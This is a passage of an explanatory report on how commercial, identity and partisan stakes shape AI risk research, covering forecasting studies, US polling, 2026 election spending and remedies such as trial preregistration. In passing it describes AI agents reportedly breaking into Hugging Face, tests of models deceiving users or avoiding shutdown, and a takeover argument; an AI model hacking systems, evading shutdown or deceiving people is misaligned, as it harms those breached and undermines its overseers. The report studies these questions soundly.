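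Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. The warning is weak evidence of candour, since companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose risks to investors.

### Where evidence of influence is missing

The developers and many of their researchers plainly have a commercial stake, but it is much less clear that this has changed what alignment researchers find. The best evidence is for an effect on the choice of subjects. Companies favour work on the model itself and on errors that customers notice, though conviction and expertise could explain much of that. The evidence on publication comes mostly from people who left one company, and the clearest complaint is about economics.

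A stronger test would follow Oostrom's study of antidepressants, which compared trials of the same drugs with different funders. It would compare developers' and outsiders' tests of the same version of a model for the same behaviour, such as deceiving its users. Both groups would need to agree on the method and register it in advance, since small changes in a prompt can change how a model behaves. The developer would also have to list the tests it ran but didn't publish. Otherwise, it could run 20 sound tests and share only the reassuring ones, like the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

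Outsiders also rely on the companies for figures on how much AI research AI systems now do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, but it used its own models to make the ratings. A high figure supports Anthropic's warnings and impresses investors. Outsiders can't easily check it. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

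Openness from AI companies would probably shorten some disputes, such as those over how often current models deceive people or ignore instructions, because the companies already hold much of the relevant data. It would do less to settle whether a far more capable system would stay under human control. Nobody has built such a system yet, so even researchers with full access and no shares in the companies would have to extrapolate from weaker systems.

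## Optimists and pessimists about AI risk

Researchers disagree widely about how AI systems far more capable than today's will behave. Many of them sum up their view as a "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Hinton shared computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, so ignorance of the technology can't explain their disagreement. Yudkowsky has warned of the danger for about twenty years. All three now have an identity stake, because each is publicly known for his answer.

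Estimates of the chance of AI "doom" differ partly because people use the word to mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate its probability. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, gave several estimates in 2023, including a 22% chance that AI takes over and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Two people who agreed with both estimates might seem to disagree if one reported the first and the other reported the second.

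### What each position rests on

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from how an AI is trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, rather than writing its goals into it, so it could perform well while having goals they never intended. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar because it provided energy, then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI with the wrong goals became much more intelligent than people, it would take the resources they need to live, and they would have no chance to correct the mistake.

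Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic mainly because they think nobody can choose or check what a trained system wants. Good behaviour in today's models reassures them very little, because a system that could defeat humanity might behave differently from one that couldn't. They may be right, but this reasoning also means that few experiments on current models could change their minds.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had answered this kind of argument two years earlier in "AI is easy to control", an essay on the AI Optimists website. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*. Their main evidence is that developers can see and change every weight in a network and choose what it learns from, which evolution could never do with a brain. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having the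 weights is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone will learn to understand the weights in time.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people arguing about AI risk pay too little attention to how AI is used. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* says they expect regulation, cost and practical difficulties to slow AI's spread. They treat AI's reliability in offices and hospitals, rather than its performance in tests, as the decisive evidence. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal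 assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over, and people could easily disagree about whether today's assistants qualify.

Some researchers hold positions in between. In a 2022 essay, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that developers may get only one try with a system able to take over, but he thought they could first learn a lot from the failures of weaker systems. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, in a reply to Byrnes's post, accepted several of Belrose and Pope's points about control. He was very optimistic about staying safe with AI that isn't much smarter than the smartest people, but he worried about AI that is much smarter and wasn't sure that Belrose and Pope were discussing such systems. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) makes a different objection to the comparison with electricity, which is that AI is far harder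 to understand.

### Two months of argument

The best test of why these camps disagree began with a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The median specialist in AI gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion hardly moved either side.

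Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research, paid for the study and recommended some of the concerned participants. The two groups argued on a forum and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The table gives each group's median answers.

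| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists | 11 AI safety and generalist researchers |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
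| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to AI after the release of GPT-4 that spring, so the news may have influenced them more than the discussion did.

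Both groups agreed that very capable AI was coming this century. They disagreed about how soon it would become dangerous after that, whether it would develop goals that led it to kill people, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, since both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well. The exact definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of it either, because the groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill most people.

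The choice of participants limits what we can learn from the study about persuasion. The sceptics had already taken part in one long discussion without becoming worried, so they were probably harder to persuade than people new to the subject. The researchers also picked people who disagreed strongly, whereas a random sample of experts would include more people with moderate views.

### Questions that could change their minds

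The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by about 2030 that would change their estimates. The one expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant 25%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants whom they call Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who was concerned. Their estimates of existential catastrophe were 22.7 points apart. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if METR found these abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. The two gave a combined probability of about 22% that METR would find them, so the gap they should expect is:

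0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = about 21.6 points

Even this question would therefore remove only about 5% of their disagreement, mostly by reassuring Yael if METR found nothing.

People who start out very confident should expect most news to change their estimates little, so what looks like stubbornness is partly a result of arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

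Among the questions due by 2030, each group would learn most from whether experts of its own kind had changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential catastrophe, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Sceptics would pay more attention to superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly saw their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence rather than as something to conform to. Either way, the result resembles O'Connor and Weatherall's model, in which distrust keeps honest scientists from agreeing.

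The forecasts are also unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose to 37%. When they spent about an hour on the same question, it fell to 17%. One participant said 90% and another 6%.

Most of the cruxes are still open, but events may have answered one. The question was whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power, which could include hacking on its own initiative. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant 30%. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the answer depends on whether stopping those agents counts as disabling a system. If it does, the participants' 2023 answers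 imply that the concerned group's median estimate of AI risk should rise to 30% and the sceptics' to 0.2%, which would leave them further apart. The break-in doesn't settle the METR question, which requires an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities.

AI has also improved faster than either side in the earlier tournament expected. Superforecasters expected an AI to first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected it in 2030, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to the benchmark results that occurred. This is evidence against the sceptics' expectations about the speed of AI progress, but weaker evidence about whether capable AI will be dangerous.

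### What experts know and whom they work with

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people can't control. Despite this split, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

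Field suspects that unfamiliarity makes experts less worried. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may read more about it. Rosenberg's study provides evidence against Field's explanation. Its sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may still reduce worry among experts who have never looked at the arguments.

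Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They separated safety researchers, who study deception by AI and risks to human survival, from ethics researchers, who study present harms such as social bias. Over 80% of collaborations were between members of the same community. If the communities were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

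The two communities are camps in the sense that their members mostly work within their own community. But people usually write papers with others who study the same subject, so this pattern could arise without hostility or an identity stake. The split between the communities also doesn't match the one between optimists and pessimists, because Belrose and Pope, who are optimists, write about safety too.

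### How a camp affects research

A researcher who expects AI to seek power will test whether models resist shutdown, while one who considers AI a normal technology will study how quickly companies adopt it. Both can do sound work and find roughly what they expected, because they are measuring different things. In Rosenberg's study, four of the concerned group's top five questions were about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI seeking power. A theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accepted would cut the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't change the sceptics' median.

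People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and greatly speeds up progress. They later reported that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. At that rate, the events they expected by the end of 2027 would arrive by about mid-2029. But they also estimated that the speedup AI was giving to AI software research was only 17% as large as they had predicted for that point. A pessimist can stress that the scenario is only a little late, while an optimist can stress that the acceleration it depends on has barely begun.

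People in the same camp don't always read an event the same way, however. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said that existential catastrophe would become more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, and the majority found such growth reassuring because it would suggest that people had learned to control powerful AI.

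### How much identity explains

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament looked for evidence that confirmed their views. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were, as people might if they mostly talk to others who agree with them.

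This fits motivated reasoning, but an expectation of sudden acceleration could also explain the extreme long-range forecasts. Anyone who expects AI progress to speed up suddenly, as Kokotajlo does, will make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and startling ones after that. Employers' interests explain little here, since neither Yudkowsky nor Narayanan works for an AI developer.

Different starting assumptions seem to explain more of the disagreement than identity does. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group found such arguments useful, and started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both are reasonable ways to approach an event with no precedent, and there is little evidence on which works better over 75 years. Rosenberg and colleagues say that training,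 personality and social incentives may influence which approach a person chooses, but they didn't measure any of these. They withheld participants' names from the report, so people could have changed their minds with little public consequence, but most people's views still changed very little.

Some participants changed their minds substantially. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% after seeing more public support for slowing AI down. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error. If loyalty to a camp had determined the answers, the sceptics should have all moved in one direction or not moved at all.

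Money has also passed between the camps. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Pope a $50,000 first prize for an essay attacking a leading argument for pessimism. Pope has said that he and others who don't think AI will doom us want to promote that view in public, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, two of his co-authors and their opponents Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to an abstract of the statement, they agree that AI's economic impact will be comparable to the internet's, that AI may keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, and that nobody has solved alignment. They want independent audits, more openness from developers, and governments that can keep track of the technology. They oppose giving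 AI control of critical systems, or letting it improve itself without anyone monitoring it.

People willing to write a joint statement are probably less attached to their camps than most, and audits are easier to agree on than forecasts. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up to their essay, says it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, and hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. Kokotajlo's group still expects progress to accelerate rapidly once AI does most AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect even very capable systems to spread through the economy gradually.

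## Party politics and views of AI risk

Optimists and pessimists about AI don't divide neatly along American party lines. If they did, a view of AI risk would become a sign of which party someone supports, and millions of voters would have an identity stake in a question that few of them have studied. Polls show that Democrats and Republicans have begun to move apart, but more over who should control AI than over whether it needs controlling.

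### How far apart the parties are

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows how many chose "more concerned", according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party's figures include independents who lean towards it.

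| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

The gap between the parties swung by 21 points in five years, and 16 of those points came after 2024, when Donald Trump won back the presidency. Most of the change since 2023 was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties changed little.

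We would expect roughly this pattern if people took their views from their party. But a Democrat could also have become more worried because the new administration loosened the rules on AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. People who expect weaker regulation have a reason to worry more, whatever their friends think.

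Pew's question is also about daily life, which covers jobs and schoolwork as well as catastrophe. Other pollsters asked about safety and control more directly. Gallup asked whether the government should keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) whether the government has done enough. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) covers regulation and foreign policy. YouGov (2026) asked about the speed of AI development, as did AP-NORC in a poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) is a September poll of likely voters.

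| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | Gallup |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News, May 2026 |
| Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | YouGov, May–June 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast in the US | 76% | 54% | Labow, September 2026 |
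| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News, May 2026 |
| Approve of how Trump handles AI policy | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 |

Large majorities of both parties want AI safety to come first. Wide gaps between the parties appear mostly when a question involves the government, foreign countries or Trump.

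The answers to the two questions about speed are harder to reconcile. The gap was 5 points in the YouGov poll and 22 in the AP-NORC poll less than four months later. Trump resisted calls to slow down between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed him. But the polls used different samples and wording, which could account for much of the change.

The Annenberg survey is a better guide to change because it interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026. The share who said that the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Both parties moved in the same direction, whereas we would expect them to move in opposite directions if views on AI had become a sign of party identity. Partisans also don't trust their own party much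 on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that only about half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their party would handle AI better.

Few polls compare the parties' views on whether AI could cause human extinction. In a 2023 survey reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, commissioned the survey, which predates most of the partisan shift that Pew found.

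Americans are more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew Research Center has polled, according to its *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026). That comparison doesn't divide people by party, so it can't show whether the American pattern by party is also unusual.

### Alliances across the parties

Politicians and activists have formed some odd alliances over AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; and Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. In the institute's own poll that month, just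 under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

A month earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for government testing before release. People who sign the same statement or sponsor the same bill may still think differently about AI. Bannon distrusts Silicon Valley, while Hinton fears that people will lose control of AI.

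The biggest fight in Congress has been over whether federal law should override state laws on AI. In 2025 some Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A House Republican then proposed a temporary version, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But only 20% of Republican voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll.

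In September 2026 Trump nevertheless argued against slowing AI down, because China might gain an advantage, and signed a voluntary accord on safety reviews with the main AI companies. Members of both parties had proposed stricter laws, but *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that none was likely to advance soon.

### The money in the 2026 elections

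AI investors and companies funded two rival networks of political committees. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, wants stricter oversight. One of its committees had raised $80 million, half from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Both networks backed candidates from both parties.

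NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the fullest results. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future chose many candidates in safe seats.

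Leading the Future and Public First competed most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million opposing him. The fight angered many OpenAI employees, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million.

By late October the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Late in the campaign, committees linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

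Democrats won the House, and some of them treated the result as a vote against the AI industry. Representative Greg Casar called it an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but they still mainly voted Republican. CBS News (2026) attributes the overall result mostly to the economy and Trump, which would have hurt Graham regardless of who paid for her advertisements.

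Donations don't guarantee a politician's support either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The money may have more effect on which party people associate with the industry. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Democrats can now present stricter AI rules as a fight against Republican donors, even though AI money also funded the other side.

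### Motivated numeracy

The legal scholar Dan Kahan has a theory of how a belief becomes a sign of group membership. One voter's opinion about guns or the climate has almost no effect on policy, but disagreeing with friends about it can harm that voter socially. People therefore judge evidence in ways that protect their place in the group, which Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. On this theory, people who reason well may be more biased than others, because they are better at finding arguments for the answer they want.

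Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, with 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw these invented results for a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream, since 223 of the 298 users improved (75%), compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (84%). At a glance the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on how a ban on carrying concealed handguns affected crime. For half of each group, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the correct answer was that the cream or the ban worked.

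People who were better with numbers were more likely to get the right answer about the skin cream, whatever their politics. With the gun ban, the most numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for the least numerate.

Later studies have mostly cast doubt on the claim that numerate people are more biased. Kahan and Peters reported a successful replication in 2017. But when Lind and colleagues asked Swedish adults to interpret figures about refugees and crime, their worldviews affected their answers, and more numerate people were less biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

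The remaining bias may not come from party loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that such experiments often can't separate the effects of party loyalty from those of prior belief. Kunda had faced the same difficulty with older experiments. Someone who already thinks gun bans reduce crime may accept their first impression of the results if it fits that belief, and look again only if it doesn't.

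Party is still a poor guide to what someone believes about AI risk, so researchers could study views of AI risk to separate the two explanations. They could show people data on AI accidents and compare the responses of Democrats and Republicans who started with the same belief. A similar test on climate change would have been easier in the 1990s than it is now.

### How climate change became a party issue

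In the late 1990s about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans, so the gap grew by roughly 35 points in a decade. The partisan gap in worry about AI has shifted faster in Pew's polls, by 16 points in two years. But Republicans were more worried at the start, and Democrats are now more worried by only 7 points.

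Party leaders had begun to diverge on climate change before voters did. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the main United Nations climate treaty in 1992. In 1997 the Clinton administration campaigned for action on warming and agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which would have required the United States to cut emissions. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser interviewed Americans before and after that autumn's debate and found that Democrats had moved towards Clinton's position and Republicans away from it. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks were also funding efforts to question the science.

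In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula put more weight on Democratic politicians than on industry in explaining Republican voters' views on climate change. They found that news stories carried Democrats' climate messages more often than Republican doubts, and argued that Republican voters were reacting against the other party. A link in time between coverage and opinion can't prove this, but it suggests that stricter AI rules could lose Republican support if Democrats become their main advocates.

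| What came before the split on climate | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| An industry paid mainly for one side of the argument | Partly present: AI money supports both strict and light rules |
| One party's leaders championed a costly policy | Mostly absent: strict bills have had sponsors from both parties |
| The parties' leaders sent opposite messages | Partly present: Trump resists a slowdown and many Democrats ran against the industry, but Republicans such as Hawley want strict rules |
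| A politician, Al Gore, became the best-known advocate | Absent: scientists and company leaders give the best-known warnings |

We can't tell from the comparison which of these conditions mattered most, because they overlapped. The most likely trigger for a partisan split over AI risk is a major law that one party passes and the other campaigns to repeal.

### Governments and what they test

Politics has already affected the evidence that governments collect. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias or freedom of speech. That June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce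 secretary, said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

The American centre's remit still included risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also had to assess foreign AI and defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked for tests of whether Chinese models repeated their government's positions. The centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek two months later. It found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and easier to misuse than American ones, and more often repeated misleading Chinese government claims.

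So there is a documented link between politics and the choice of what to test, but the sequence of events doesn't show that politics changed the results. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so other researchers can repeat many of the tests. The new names don't show that either government abandoned alignment research. The American plan called for work on understanding and controlling AI, and the British institute started a £15 million fund for alignment research in the same month.

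Britain also shows that such an institute can survive a change of governing party. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and a Labour government renamed it but kept it running. The American institute began under a Democratic administration, and a Republican one that openly rejected the old approach gave it a new name and remit. Both governments dropped bias from their institute's focus, so the institutes' future tests will probably provide much more evidence about weapons than about bias, regardless of which does more harm.

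## Measures that weaken the effect of stakes

People with something to gain will always do or pay for some of the research on important questions, because they often have the money, data or expertise. Journals, funders and researchers have tried several ways to limit how much those stakes affect the evidence. In late 2026, AI developers began trying another way by letting outside evaluators work inside their offices.

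### Registering trials in advance

To register a trial, researchers record in a public database what they will measure and which outcome matters most, before they have any results. This makes it harder to hide a failed trial, or to switch to whichever outcome came out well. Suppose a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is:

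1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

With 20 outcomes it is about 40%, so researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can often report success with a useless drug.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers registered in advance all 25 of the trials published in 2000 or later, but none of the 30 earlier ones. Of the earlier trials, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the later trials.

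Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. If the two successful trials weren't among those 12, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have claimed success by picking an outcome after seeing the results, which is almost exactly the old rate.

A shift to outcomes that are harder to improve doesn't explain why fewer of the later trials found a benefit. Going by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged a treatment by something like blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, seven of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, and only one of 21 later ones did.

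Kaplan and Irvin warn that they can't show registration caused the change. The number of trials is small, and the institute had become more involved in running them. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which left new treatments less room to help. A low success rate is normal for very large trials anyway. Of the 120 in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Still, Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials shrank after journals began to require registration, which makes it more likely that registration helps.

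Registering trials mainly affects what gets published. A company can still register a trial that compares its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival drug, and the MACH alcohol trial could have been registered with a main outcome that left out cancer.

### Disclosure

Disclosure tells readers who might be biased and leaves them to allow for it. This works badly when almost everyone has something to disclose. Among the heart trials published from 2000 onwards, 18 of the 25 articles had a disclosure section, and all 18 listed at least one author who had consulted for industry. A reader couldn't use these disclosures to decide which trials to doubt. Disclosure is more useful for comparing many studies at once, as the reviews of soft drinks did.

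Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average, and those who earned more if it was high suggested about $20. When the experimenters told the guessers how the advisers were paid, the biased advisers suggested about $24.

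The guessers were more sceptical when they knew of the conflict, going about $6 below the advice, compared with about $3 when they didn't know. But the advice was also $4 higher, so their guesses still ended up higher. Cain and colleagues think the advisers felt that a warning gave them permission to exaggerate, and that they needed to exaggerate more to offset it. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers reported a similar effect with advice on house prices.

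Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. Cain has an identity stake in this argument, since he is defending his own best-known result. Scientists have more to lose than a volunteer who gives advice about coins, because critics can check their papers for years. In a later experiment, advisers could decline the conflict of interest, and more of them did when they had to disclose it. This may be the best argument for disclosure rules.

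### Working with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents look for a measurement for which their theories predict different results, and agree in advance what each result would mean. A neutral group often collects the data or settles arguments. This weakens the effect of stakes on the study's design, because neither side can choose a test that only it could win, and on how each side judges the results, because it committed to an interpretation before seeing them.

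The method worked well in a dispute about whether money makes people happier. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had found in 2010 that everyday happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as go-between, and published their joint findings in 2023. Happiness rose with income up to $100,000 among happy and unhappy people alike, but above that it barely rose among the least happy. Kahneman's earlier questions had identified unhappy people better than they distinguished fairly happy people from very happy ones, so both studies had been partly right.

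Agreement between opponents doesn't test assumptions they share. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* that the joint paper treats a comparison between people as if it showed how more money affects a person. Unhappy people who earn $200,000 may be unhappy for different reasons from those who earn $50,000, so comparing them can't show how a pay rise would affect either group.

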